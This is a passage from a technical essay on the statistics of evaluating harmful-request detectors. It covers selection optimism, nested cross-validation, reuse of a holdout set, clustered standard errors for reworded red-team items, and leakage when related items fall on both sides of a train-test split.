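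Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, argue that low variance in a selection criterion is at least as important as being unbiased, or right on average, because a noisy criterion allows the developer to overfit the choice of model as well as the model itself. For example, in the *τ* = 0.3 row of the normal model above, switching to a criterion that overstates every candidate's error by two points but has a third of the noise would make the reported error badly wrong. It would still reduce the loss from choosing from 0.22 points to 0.04, because a bias that all candidates share doesn't affect their order.

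In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) reanalysed a large body of benchmark data on tuning, the search over settings such as penalties and learning rates. They found that overtuning, their term for overfitting that results from pushing the validation error too low, was more common than people had assumed, usually mild and occasionally severe. The data came from general machine-learning benchmarks, so how often overtuning happens with safety classifiers is unknown, but the calculations above would suggest mild losses with a few severe exceptions.

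How much a wrong choice matters also depends on the goal. Arlot and Celisse distinguish estimation, where the aim is a model with low error, from identification, where the aim is to find the true model. In estimation, picking the second best of two nearly equal candidates does little harm, but in identification any choice other than the true model is a failure. They cite a proof that, in regression, no selection method can be optimal for both. A developer who wants a working detector is doing estimation. Identification would matter to a researcher who wants to conclude from the winning probe that layer 31 is where a model represents danger, and a narrow win is weak evidence for that conclusion.

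### Nested cross-validation

Ordinary cross-validation uses the same scores to choose a recipe and to report how good it is. Nested cross-validation uses separate items for the two jobs:

1. Divide the items into outer folds, say five, and set one aside.
2. Run ordinary cross-validation on the other four, with its own inner folds, for every recipe on the list. Choose the recipe with the lowest average error.
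3. Train that recipe on all the items in the four folds and measure its error on the fold set aside.
4. Do the same with each of the other outer folds set aside in turn, making a fresh choice of recipe every time.
5. Average the five outer errors and report the result.
6. Run ordinary cross-validation on all the items to choose the recipe for deployment, and train the final classifier on everything.

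Nested cross-validation tests each chosen recipe on an outer fold that wasn't used to choose it, so the luck that helped the recipe win doesn't carry over to the reported score. With 100 equally good recipes at 10% error and *r* = 0.8, ordinary cross-validation would report about 9.25% error for the winner. Nested cross-validation would report about 10%, or slightly more because each round trains on fewer items.

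Nested cross-validation corrects the reported score but doesn't improve the choice of recipe. Step 6 picks the same recipe that ordinary cross-validation would have picked, with the same risk that it scored well by luck. The five outer rounds may also each pick a different recipe, in which case the average score describes the whole routine of searching and training rather than any particular detector. Strong disagreement between rounds is useful to know about because it means the data can't separate the leading recipes. Nested cross-validation also doesn't fix wrong labels, and related items can still end up on both sides of a split.

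The method also takes a lot of computation. Baygin and colleagues give the number of training runs as *K*ₒ(*K*ᵢ*L* + 1), for *K*ₒ outer folds, *K*ᵢ inner folds and *L* recipes. For the 480 combinations of layer and pooling rule counted earlier, five outer and five inner folds need 12,005 runs, plus 2,401 for the final choice. That is feasible for linear probes on stored activations. For a guard model, even 20 recipes would mean 505 rounds of fine-tuning before the final choice. A developer with plenty of data can get the same protection with less computation from a large, untouched test set, and Baygin and colleagues say that nesting may add little when a fully specified model is evaluated only once on such a set.

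### How much data to hold out

A developer who uses one fixed validation set has to decide how large to make it. More validation items give a better choice among worse classifiers, because fewer items remain for training. Kearns, in *A Bound on the Error of Cross Validation*, put this trade-off into a formula. It applies to a single split in which the developer trains models of increasing size and keeps the one with the lowest validation error. With high probability,

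$$\text{error of the chosen model}\le\min_{d}\left\{\varepsilon(d)+\rho\big(d,(1-h)m\big)\right\}+c\sqrt{\frac{\log d_{\max}}{h\,m}}$$

Here *m* is the total number of items, *h* is the share held out and *c* is a constant. The lowest error any model with *d* parameters could reach is *ε*(*d*), and *ρ* is an allowance for overfitting when the model learns from the remaining (1 − *h*)*m* items. The last term allows for the error added by choosing on a finite validation set. It depends on *d*ₘₐₓ, the largest size considered, only through a logarithm, so a long list of candidates doesn't require a much larger validation set. Holding out more items shrinks the last term but increases *ρ*.

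Kearns tested the bound on an artificial problem. Each item was a number between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternated across *s* segments of equal width. Each sample had 5,000 items, with 30% of the labels flipped at random. When *s* was 10, holding out anything from 10% to 50% gave almost the same result. When *s* was 100, holding out half was clearly worse than holding out a tenth. Holding out about 10% was close to the best choice throughout, including at *s* = 500.

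Small validation sets suit complex problems because training needs the data more. Random label errors increase that need. In Kearns's overfitting allowance, they cut the effective number of training items from *m* to (1 − 2*η*)²*m*, where *η* is the share of flipped labels. Flipping 30% of labels leaves the equivalent of about a sixth of the items. The same share of random errors also means that ranking candidates takes about six times as many validation items.

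Holding out 10% of the data for validation is a poor rule for safety classifiers. In Kearns's problem, a model with half the necessary number of segments has at least 25% error, so even a small validation set will rule it out. Probes from neighbouring layers, however, may differ by less than a percentage point. If 500 of 5,000 items are held out, the standard error is 1.3 points for a detector with 10% error. That is enough data to reject clearly bad candidates, but far too little to rank the good ones or report how well the chosen one works.

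### When earlier scores guide the next candidate

So far the developer has listed the candidates before scoring any of them. In practice, people look at the scores and then choose what to try next. For example, if a probe at layer 30 does well, they train more probes at nearby layers, and if a new pooling rule helps, they keep it and adjust the penalty. Every decision carries a little information about the validation items into the next candidate, even though nobody trains on those items.

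This kind of reuse, which statisticians call adaptive, can cause much larger errors in the scores than testing a long list of candidates fixed in advance. The largest error in any score is of the order of √(log *K*/*n*) for *K* fixed candidates and *n* items, but it can reach the order of √(*K*/*n*) when the candidates are designed adaptively, as Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) explain in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*.

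Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, give a small example that can be worked out by hand. An analyst has *n* items, each described by *d* numbers, and wants a linear model, a list of weights *u* of total length 1, for which the weighted sum *u*ᵀ*x* is as high as possible on average. Unknown to the analyst, the numbers are pure noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so every possible *u* has a true average of exactly 0. The analyst proceeds as follows:

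1. For each of the *d* numbers, ask whether its average over the items is positive or negative.
2. Give that number a weight of +1/√*d* or −1/√*d* to match.
3. Measure the average of *u*ᵀ*x* on the same items.

The average of one number over the items is itself random, with standard deviation 1/√*n*, and its expected size regardless of sign is √(2/(π*n*)). Since the weights match the signs, all *d* averages now count in the model's favour. Each adds √(2/(π*n*))/√*d*, so the expected score is

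$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

With 2,000 items and 2,000 numbers, this is 0.80, although the true value is 0. If the analyst had instead fixed 2,000 unrelated models in advance and kept the best, the winner's expected score would have been only about 0.08. Both analysts ask roughly 2,000 questions of the data, but the adaptive one combines the answers. Each answer in step 1 was only a plus or a minus, so a developer who looks only at whether a change helped still has this problem.

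A second paper by the same team, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015), describes a simulation closer to building a classifier. They generated 10,000 training items and 10,000 holdout items, each with 10,000 random features and a label decided by a coin flip. The simulated analyst kept features that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, then classified items by a vote of the 500 strongest. The classifier appeared to be more than 63% accurate on both sets, but its accuracy on fresh data was 50% because the labels were random. According to the paper, neither cross-validation nor the bootstrap (which resamples the data) would have fixed this, because the same items would still have been used both to select features and to judge the result.

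A developer follows much the same procedure when they use the validation score to decide which of the thousands of entries in an activation vector to add or drop. Real activations do contain information about harm, so a real probe's score would reflect both that information and this kind of false gain.

### The reusable holdout

The second paper also proposes a remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout. The analyst can do anything with the training set but never sees the holdout set directly. For each candidate, the algorithm does the following:

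1. It computes the candidate's average score on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds a little random noise, it reports the training score.
3. If they differ by more, it reports the holdout score with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget is used up, it stops answering.

In step 2 the analyst learns only that the training score was about right, which reveals very little about the holdout items. The noise in step 3 hides the influence of any single item. The idea comes from differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics about a group while protecting the privacy of the people in it. Dwork and colleagues prove that the holdout set can stay valid for a number of questions that grows exponentially with its size, as long as the analyst overfits only a limited number of times. In the coin-flip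 simulation, Thresholdout stopped the classifier from overfitting the holdout set. When 20 of the features had a weak real connection to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

Thresholdout is too coarse, though, for choosing among close candidates. The simulations used a threshold of 0.04, so a reported accuracy could be off by as much as four percentage points, and even this threshold was lower than the proof requires. B and C differ by only 0.8 points. If their training and validation scores agreed to within four points, the developer would get back two training scores, which are weak evidence of which detector is better. A probe with thousands of weights may fit its training items much better than new ones, in which case nearly every question would use up some of the budget. Thresholdout seems better suited to guarding a final test set against occasional reuse than to ranking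 100 probes.

### Similar candidates overfit less

Adaptive reuse of a test set has caused visible overfitting in some cases and hardly any in others. Dwork and colleagues point to Kaggle, a company that runs machine-learning competitions, where contestants can repeatedly submit models and see their scores on one test set. When the organisers rescore the final entries on unused data, the scores are often lower. Researchers have also reused the test images of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image-recognition benchmarks, for many years. When another team built new test sets for both, accuracy dropped overall, but the models that had done better on the old images generally did better on the new ones.

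Mania and colleagues suggest that similarity between models is part of the explanation. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and counted how often both were right or both wrong on the same image. The average was 85%, compared with the 62% expected for models with the same accuracies but unrelated mistakes. The more alike two models are, the less their scores can differ by luck.

Converting these figures into the correlation used above gives an *r* of about 0.6. Under the formula, the optimism is therefore √0.4, or 63%, of what it would be for unrelated models. A second experiment used an automatic search that designs new networks after seeing how earlier ones scored. Twenty of its networks, with an average accuracy of 96.8% on CIFAR-10, agreed on 97.5% of images. Despite this high agreement, *r* is again only about 0.6, because models that are nearly always right agree on most images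 whatever mistakes they make. A developer should therefore compute the correlation of the errors rather than rely on the raw rate of agreement.

Mania and colleagues also calculated how many models one could test on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with 95% confidence that every measured accuracy is within one point of the truth. For models fixed in advance, the standard argument allows 257,397, and accounting for the similarity between models allows about four times as many. Red-team sets allow far fewer. With 2,000 items, the measured accuracy of a candidate with a 10% error rate will be off by more than a point about one time in seven, so the 95% guarantee fails even for a single candidate.

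It is an open question whether detectors of harmful text are as similar to one another as image models are. Probes trained on the same activations with different seeds probably make very similar mistakes, while a probe and a guard model probably differ more. If so, the developer can try many seeds with little added optimism, but comparing different types of detector requires more validation data. The developer can check this by computing *r*, which requires only the candidates' answers on the validation set.

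Most of the theory of adaptive reuse assumes independent items. Under that assumption, efficient methods can use *n* items to answer on the order of *n*² adaptively chosen questions accurately. Rapoport, Cohen and Stemmer (2025) prove in *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* that when items may be related, methods that protect the data by adding noise to each answer can fail after only on the order of *n* questions, even if each question would get an accurate answer from a fresh sample.

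## Related items and the effective sample size

The 2,000 validation items in the running example come from only 100 source requests, each reworded 20 times. A candidate that misses one wording of a request will often miss others, because they share a topic, an intention and much of their vocabulary. After the first few wordings, each new one adds little information about how often the candidate fails. The standard errors so far assume 2,000 independent items, so the measured error rates are much less precise than those standard errors suggest.

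### Variance inflation

Let *y* be 1 for an item the candidate gets wrong and 0 for one it gets right. If the candidate's true error is *e*, each *y* has variance *e*(1 − *e*). Here, a cluster is the set of rewordings of one request. The within-cluster correlation *ρ* is the correlation between the *y*s of two items from the same cluster, so those *y*s have covariance *ρe*(1 − *e*). The *y*s of items from different clusters have zero covariance.

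The variance of an average of *n* items is the sum of all their variances and covariances, divided by *n*². There are *n* variances. In clusters of *m* items, each item also has *m* − 1 partners, which adds *n*(*m* − 1) covariances:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{measured error})=\frac{n\,e(1-e)+n(m-1)\rho\,e(1-e)}{n^2}=\frac{e(1-e)}{n}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big]$$

The factor in brackets is the variance inflation, which survey statisticians call the design effect. Dividing *n* by it gives the effective sample size, and the standard error grows by its square root. For a candidate with 10% error in the running example:

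| ρ | Chance of missing a second wording after missing the first | Variance inflation | Effective sample size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1 | 2,000 | 0.67 points |
| 0.1 | 19% | 2.9 | 690 | 1.14 points |
| 0.3 | 37% | 6.7 | 299 | 1.74 points |
| 0.5 | 55% | 10.5 | 190 | 2.17 points |
| 1 | 100% | 20 | 100 | 3.00 points |

Adding more rewordings of each request barely increases the effective sample size. With *ρ* at 0.3, writing ten times as many would raise it from 299 to 329, and no number of them could raise it above 333. Spreading the original 2,000 items over 400 requests, with five wordings each, would raise it to 909.

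Optimism grows by the same factor as the standard error if the correlation between the candidates' scores stays the same. For the best of 100 equally good candidates with scores correlated at 0.8, optimism rises from 0.75 points to 1.9 points if *ρ* is 0.3 and to 2.4 points if *ρ* is 0.5.

### When the question is which candidate is better

To compare two candidates, the developer needs the within-cluster correlation of the difference between their errors, which may be very different from either candidate's *ρ*. Requests that are hard for every candidate make each score less certain, but their effect cancels out in the comparison. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, makes this point about an experiment where four models answered the same 120 prompts. Applying the usual variance inflation would have adjusted the comparisons between models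 in the wrong direction.

The differences can also cluster strongly. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. For each of the nine pairs of neighbours in the ranking, Kotawala calculated how many questions a test at the 5% level would need to detect a gap of the observed size four times out of five. The benchmark was too small for four of the nine pairs when the questions were treated as independent, and for six when they were clustered by subject. The fourth and fifth models differed by 6.6 points, a gap that would take only 432 independent questions to detect. But the gap came mostly from a few subjects, and clustering by subject raised the requirement to 13,621.

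In the running example, B is wrong and C right on 66 items, and the reverse is true on 50. If the items were independent, C's lead of 0.8 points would have a standard error of 0.54. If the differences between B and C have a correlation of 0.1 among rewordings of the same request, the standard error rises to 0.92, and two equally good candidates would end up at least this far apart about 40% of the time. At a correlation of 0.3, the standard error is 1.39, and a gap this large would appear more than half the time. Reliably detecting a true gap of 0.8 points takes about 7,100 independent items by Kotawala's formula, or about 20,600 items from 1,030 requests if each request has 20 rewordings and the correlation is 0.1. C's entire lead could come from a single request if B missed most of its wordings and C caught them.

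### Estimating the error from the data

A cluster-robust standard error doesn't require an estimate of *ρ*. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it for language-model evaluations with related questions. Apart from a negligible correction, the formula amounts to

$$\text{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(y_i-\bar y)\Big)^2}$$

where *ȳ* is the measured error and the outer sum runs over the clusters. The developer counts the errors in each cluster, subtracts the number expected at the average rate, squares the result and adds up the squares.

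C has 200 errors, an average of two per request. Suppose it gets 12 wordings wrong for each of ten requests, two wrong for each of another 40, and none wrong for the other 50. The squared differences from the average are 10² for each of the ten requests, zero for each of the 40, and 2² for each of the 50, for a total of 1,200. The square root is 34.6, and dividing by 2,000 gives a standard error of 1.73 points, which corresponds to a *ρ* of about 0.3. To compare two candidates, the developer replaces *y* with the difference between their errors.

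The calculation should treat harmful and benign requests separately. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) explains why for a related problem, repeated judgments by one model. If a detector misses 18% of harmful items and flags 2% of benign ones, two wordings of one request will have correlated errors just because they belong to the same class. Pooling the classes gives a *ρ* of 0.07 and a variance inflation of 2.4, even if the errors within each class are independent. The developer fixed the number of harmful and benign requests in advance, so this part of the variation is not random.

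A bootstrap that resamples whole clusters does the same job for measures without a simple formula, such as AUROC:

1. Draw 100 source requests at random from the original 100, allowing repeats.
2. Keep all 20 wordings of each request drawn, as many times as it was drawn.
3. Calculate the score on this new set.
4. Repeat thousands of times. The standard deviation of the scores is the standard error.

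The developer can also choose a winner in every round and count how often C wins. Existing software can do this, such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models.

Resampling single items instead would give the wrong answer, no matter how many rounds the developer ran. *KinyaMed* (2026) has an extreme case, an evaluation set of 17,942 rows built from nine sentences. According to the paper, resampling the rows estimates how much the score would change with more permutations of those nine sentences, but anyone deploying the system needs to know how it would do on nine different sentences.

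Both methods tend to give standard errors that are too small when there are few clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum. It reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, a test meant to give a false positive 5% of the time gives one 8% to 12% of the time. The running example has 100 requests, but only 50 are benign, so the estimate of its false positive rate has only the minimum number of clusters.

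The two corrections can also lead to different conclusions. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) had 360 runs on 36 facts, with a *ρ* of 0.077 and a variance inflation of 1.69. For one comparison, the interval based on variance inflation included zero, but the cluster bootstrap interval did not. The paper relies on the bootstrap interval because the bootstrap resamples the statistic used in the comparison. With only 36 clusters, though, that interval may be too narrow.

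One way around the problem is to take *ρ* from other data. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on a mathematics benchmark and a programming benchmark. When all the problems came from one or two sources per group, a cluster bootstrap had almost nothing to resample. On the programming benchmark, its 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time with two sources and never with one. Ordinary intervals widened using a *ρ* from earlier results contained it at least 93% of the time. Another option for small evaluations is a Bayesian model that includes the clusters. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several methods on simulated clusters, and only this one had the intended coverage at every sample size.

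### The threshold has its own effective sample size

A set of related items has no single effective sample size, because *ρ* depends on what the developer measures. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, proves this for thresholds. If a developer sets a threshold so that a share *p* of a benign sample falls below it, the share of new benign items below it will vary with variance

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\big[1+(m-1)\rho(p)\big]$$

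where *ρ*(*p*) is the correlation between two related items falling on the same side of the threshold. In one collection of documents, 1,000 related rows were worth about 217 independent ones for a threshold at the median but 621 for one at the 95th percentile. The correlation between the raw scores can be misleading. In a set of reading-comprehension questions it was practically zero, while the correlation between falling above or below the 90th percentile was 0.064.

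For a detector, the developer should therefore calculate *ρ* from the flags at the chosen threshold. With 1,000 independent benign items and a target of 1% false positives, the true rate would typically miss the target by about 0.3 percentage points. If the items are instead 20 rewordings each of 50 requests and *ρ* is 0.3, it would typically miss by about 0.8 points, so a true rate of 2% would not be surprising. In the worst case, the ten highest-scoring items, which set the threshold, are all rewordings of one benign request.

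### Requests crossed with attack templates

Red-team sets often combine every request with every attack template, as one of the Gemini probe evaluations did. Items are then related in two directions, since two items can share a request or a template. Suppose there are *R* requests and *T* templates, with correlation *ρ*ᵣ between errors on the same request and *ρ*ₜ between errors on the same template. If the two effects simply add, the variance is

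$$e(1-e)\left[\frac{\rho_r}{R}+\frac{\rho_t}{T}+\frac{1-\rho_r-\rho_t}{RT}\right]$$

With 100 requests, 20 templates, *ρ*ᵣ = 0.3 and *ρ*ₜ = 0.1, the 2,000 items have an effective sample size of 120, and the standard error is 2.7 points. Ignoring the correlation within templates would give 1.74 points. The templates add more to the standard error than the requests do, despite their lower correlation, because there are fewer of them. At the same correlations, the 8,800 items that SORRY-Bench's 20 mutations produce would have an effective sample size of 174. With 20 templates, adding more requests could not raise the effective sample size above 200.

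A two-way clustered standard error accounts for correlation among items that share a request and among items that share a template. The developer calculates the variance with requests as clusters, adds the variance with templates as clusters, and subtracts the ordinary variance because both include it. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) used this correction in a study of political bias, where up to 2,700 invented biographies each answered up to 116 survey questions. The large effects remained statistically significant, but several of the small ones, for race and age, did not.

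The template term drops out of the formula if the developer only wants to know how a candidate handles these 20 templates, because the templates are then fixed. But a deployed detector will face templates that nobody has written yet, which is a reason to keep the term. The formula still assumes that new templates resemble the old ones, and attackers have a strong incentive to write different ones.

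### What published evaluations report

In practice, *ρ* varies a lot. Miller calculated ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM asks the same mathematics questions in ten languages. The clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, 1.88 times on MGSM and 1.10 times on RACE-H.

Qiu also checked the formula's predictions against held-out results. GSM-Symbolic contains many variants of each of its mathematics templates. For one small model, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, but 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. SWE-bench Verified, which takes programming tasks from 12 software repositories, had a much lower correlation between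 related items.

| Evaluation | Cluster | Items per cluster | ρ | Variance inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-H (Miller) | Passage | 3.3 on average | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (Qiu) | Repository | 20 | 0.04 | 1.7 |
| MGSM (Miller) | Question in ten languages | 10 | 0.28 | 3.5 |
| *Who Gets Named* | Prompt | 20 | 0.26 | 5.9 |
| GSM-Symbolic (Qiu) | Template | 10 | 0.74 | 7.7 |
| DROP (Miller) | Passage | 16 on average | 0.5 | 9.3 |

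The correlations for Miller's benchmarks can be calculated from the published errors if all clusters are the same size. For GSM-Symbolic, the measured variance actually grew about twelvefold. The formula assumes unlimited templates, but the comparison set of 100 used a large share of those available, which made its score unusually stable. Once Qiu allowed for this, the predictions were typically within a few percent.

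Rewordings of a harmful request seem closer to translations of a question or variants of a template than to tasks from one repository, so 0.3 and 0.5 are plausible values for the running example. However, none of these figures comes from the errors of a safety detector, and Qiu found that *ρ* differed between systems on the same benchmark, from 0.007 to 0.073 on SWE-bench Verified. A developer should estimate *ρ* for each candidate, because a higher *ρ* gives a detector the same unfair advantage as a smaller validation set.

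### Adaptive reuse of related items

Related items also weaken the protection that differential privacy gives a reused validation set. Kontorovich, Sadigurschi and Stemmer (2022), in *Adaptive Data Analysis with Correlated Observations*, measure the relation between items by what they call Gibbs-dependence:

$$\psi=\sup_{x}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\lVert \mu_i(\cdot)-\mu_i(\cdot\mid x^{-i})\big\rVert_{\mathrm{TV}}$$

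Here *μᵢ*(·) is the distribution of item *i* when nothing is known about the rest of the dataset, and *μᵢ*(·|*x*⁻ⁱ) is its distribution when every other item is known. The double bars stand for total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give any event. The formula averages this distance over the items, using the dataset that makes the average largest. *ψ* is 0 when the items are independent and close to 1 when each item is fully predictable from the others.

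Kontorovich and colleagues prove that if a differentially private method with privacy parameter *ε* gives answers within *α* of the true averages on the sample, then, given enough items, those answers are also very likely to be within *α* + 10*ε* + 2*ψ* of the population averages. Dependence therefore adds at most 2*ψ* to the error. If *ψ* is no larger than the accuracy the developer wants, the developer can answer about as many adaptive questions with related items as with independent ones. The early failures that Rapoport and colleagues proved possible must come from stronger dependence than this.

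Rewordings of a request are strongly dependent. Anyone who has read 19 of them can predict what the twentieth will be about, so *ψ* in the running example is probably close to 1. The theorem then allows an error of up to 200 percentage points and so provides no guarantee.

Kontorovich and colleagues also show that the theorem can't be improved by more than a constant factor. Their example starts with one random number between 0 and 1. Each item in the dataset is a copy of this number with probability *ψ*, and otherwise a fresh random number. A differentially private algorithm can find the recurring number, and the analyst then asks what share of items equals it. The share is about *ψ* in the sample but zero in a new dataset, which will have a different recurring number. The privacy noise hides the influence of any single item, but the recurring number would still stand out if one copy were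 missing, so the algorithm can still find it.

The same thing can happen when a developer tunes a detector against 20 wordings of one request. Noise that hides one wording will not hide the request, so the developer can still learn to catch that specific request. This could lower measured error on the 2,000 items by up to one percentage point, but would barely help on new requests. Hiding the entire request would require noise about 20 times as large, and Thresholdout was already too coarse to separate B from C.

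Removing items can help instead. For a chain of items in which each depends directly only on its neighbours, Kontorovich and colleagues prove that keeping every *t*-th item reduces the dependence from *ψ* to at most *ψᵗ*. The turns of a long conversation might behave somewhat like such a chain. This doesn't work for rewordings of a request, because the first and twentieth are as closely related as the first and second. The developer would have to keep only one wording per request, which leaves 100 independent items and a standard error of 3 points.

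### When nobody recorded the clusters

All these corrections require the developer to know which items are related. A dataset may record the source request but not the attacker, or provide only the text and a label. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) reviewed nine public safety disclosures from AI developers, none of which reported how the test items were related. Kaur, who works in the research lab of a security company, proposes that developers publish *ρ* and the effective sample size with every result. She also argues that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the response to the last, has run one trial rather than a hundred.

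Failing to record who wrote each item can matter even if items by the same attacker are only slightly related. When clusters differ in size, the *m* in the formula becomes the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the number of items. Noonan extends this correction to thresholds. In the dataset of Ganguli and colleagues, about 50 workers wrote most of the attacks, so although the average is 120 attacks per worker, the corrected *m* is at least 500. With an *m* of 500, a correlation of just 0.01 between attacks by the same worker would inflate the variance sixfold, making the 38,961 attacks equivalent to about 6,500 independent ones.

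The developer can try to reconstruct the clusters, for example by grouping items with similar wording or the same topic, but different groupings can lead to different conclusions. When Kotawala replaced the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro with 28 half-subjects, the benchmark was too small for five of the nine comparisons. With four groups based on difficulty, it was too small for all nine. With random groups, it was too small for four, the same number as when the questions were treated as independent, which suggests that the method doesn't create clusters where there are none.

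Reporting the result under several groupings is more honest than picking one. *SameFact* (2026), a safety benchmark made of matched pairs, first resampled whole pairs and then repeated the analysis with 43 template families as clusters. A developer who has no reason to prefer one grouping can use the largest standard error. This still doesn't account for a cluster that can't be identified from the text, such as the prompts of one attacker who tried the same trick on twenty topics.

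## Related items on both sides of a split, and attacks aimed at one candidate

Related items make a validation score less precise. They can also inflate it if wordings of one request are in both the training set and the validation set, because a candidate can then score well by recognising requests it has already seen. The comparison is also unfair when people collected the attacks by trying to beat one particular system. Either problem can put the wrong candidate first, and collecting more items of the same kind doesn't help.

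### How random folds reward memorising

Suppose the 2,000 validation items in the running example are one fold of a larger set. A program wrote 100 wordings of each of the 100 source requests, and the developer assigned the 10,000 items to five folds at random. The leak then works like this:

1. Random assignment spreads every request over all five folds, so each wording in the validation fold has about 80 relatives in the training folds.
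2. All wordings of a request normally carry the same label.
3. In training, a candidate can reduce its error by learning what marks out each request, such as a rare chemical name, and attaching the label to that.
4. The same marks turn up in the validation fold, and the candidate answers correctly.
5. A new request doesn't have those marks, so this part of what the candidate learned is useless.

If one attacker wrote hundreds of harmful prompts and no benign ones, a candidate can also learn that attacker's style instead of what harm looks like.

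As a rough model, let a candidate recognise a share *q* of the validation items and get all of those right, while on the rest it does as well as it would on new requests. Then

$$\text{measured error}=(1-q)\times\text{error on new requests}$$

Candidates differ in how much they memorise, so the leak affects their order as well as their scores. With invented values of *q*:

| Candidate | Share recognised | Measured error | Error on new requests |
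|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| B | 5% | 10.8% | 11.4% |
| C | 25% | 10.0% | 13.3% |

C has the lowest measured error but the highest error on new requests. Repeating the cross-validation with other random folds would give the same misleading ranking.

Wrong labels make this worse. If a labeller marks a harmless source request as harmful, all 100 wordings of it get the wrong label. A candidate that memorises requests learns that label from 80 of them and is marked correct for repeating it on the other 20, while a candidate that classifies the content correctly is marked wrong on all 20.

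### How large the effect can be

The clearest controlled experiment comes from a field with no connection to language models, the identification of drones by their radio signals. Researchers there often cut a few long recordings into many short segments and assign the segments to folds at random. Shulman (2026), in *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, simulated this with eight recordings per class, 50 segments per recording and 20 features per segment. One feature differed between the two classes, by just enough for an ideal classifier to reach about 65% accuracy on new recordings. The other 19 contained an offset that was the same throughout a recording and had nothing to do with its class. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, got these accuracies:

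| Size of the offset (relative to noise) | Random folds | Folds grouped by recording |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.8% | 61.7% |
| 1 | 90.3% | 56.6% |
| 2 | 99.5% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 100.0% | 49.7% |

In the last row, the classifier gets a perfect score with random folds but does no better than chance on new recordings. Logistic regression, a simpler model, had about 58% accuracy with grouped folds at the two largest offsets. That is higher than the random forest's accuracy, but the margins of error overlap.

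It would be natural to assume that only complex candidates can memorise like this. The theory in the same paper suggests otherwise. By a theorem of Thomas Cover's, if *N* points lie in *p* dimensions without any special alignment, the probability that a linear classifier (through the origin) can reproduce a given labelling of them is

$$C(N,p)=2^{1-N}\sum_{k=0}^{p-1}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

This equals 1 as long as *N* is no larger than *p*, and it falls to 1/2 when *N* is 2*p*. A Llama-3.3-70B activation vector has 8,192 entries, so a linear probe could attach any labels to 100 requests, or even to 8,000. Whether it does depends on how tightly the wordings of each request cluster and how strongly the developer regularises. Candidate A's simplicity therefore doesn't guarantee that its *q* is zero, and a developer can't correct for the leak by counting weights.

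The effect is not always this large. On real recordings of two drone models, Shulman found that macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the classes) fell from 0.74 with random folds to 0.46 with grouped ones, which is about chance. But *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (Shulman, 2026) reports an inconclusive result from a preregistered experiment on predicting the flight of small drones. A quarter of one model's training data came from the evaluation flights, and this lowered its error by about 12%, but the 95% interval for the difference just included zero. An earlier, less controlled run had shown a large gap.

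Hornung, Nalenz and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings*, give some idea of when the leak matters. They simulated clustered regression data. When all the features varied freely within clusters, the error estimates from random folds were slightly too low with ten clusters and about right with 50. When one feature was constant within each cluster, the estimates were often considerably too low. Wordings of one request share a topic and a label, so red-team data look more like the second case.

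### Shared authors in abusive-language data

Hate speech researchers encountered this problem years before guard models existed. In *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (2019), Arango, Pérez and Poblete re-examined two models with published F1 scores above 0.9 on a popular set of tweets labelled racist, sexist or neither. Two users had written 65% of the hateful tweets. A program that only recognised those two accounts would have had a macro-F1 of 0.87.

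Both models also had more basic leaks. One had learned its word representations from all the tweets, including the test tweets. For the other, every hateful tweet was copied before the data was split, which put copies of the same tweet on both sides. Arango and colleagues fixed these errors, then split the data so that no author appeared in both the training and test sets.

| Macro-F1 | 2017 model | 2018 model |
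|---|---|---|
| Original procedure, replicated | 0.931 | 0.945 |
| Basic leaks fixed, random folds | 0.731 | 0.796 |
| No shared authors | 0.439 | 0.349 |

The 2018 model was ahead in the first two rows and behind in the third, where it caught only 3.5% of the hateful tweets. A developer should worry about this kind of reversal, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The random folds used three classes while the split by author used two, and the last row averages only three splits of a dataset in which a few people wrote nearly all the hateful tweets.

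Spreading the training data over more authors helped. The team capped each user at 250 tweets per class and added hateful tweets from another dataset. This roughly halved the number of training tweets, but F1 for hateful tweets in a third dataset rose from about 0.21 to 0.53 for one model and 0.62 for the other.

### Probes and guard models on unseen data

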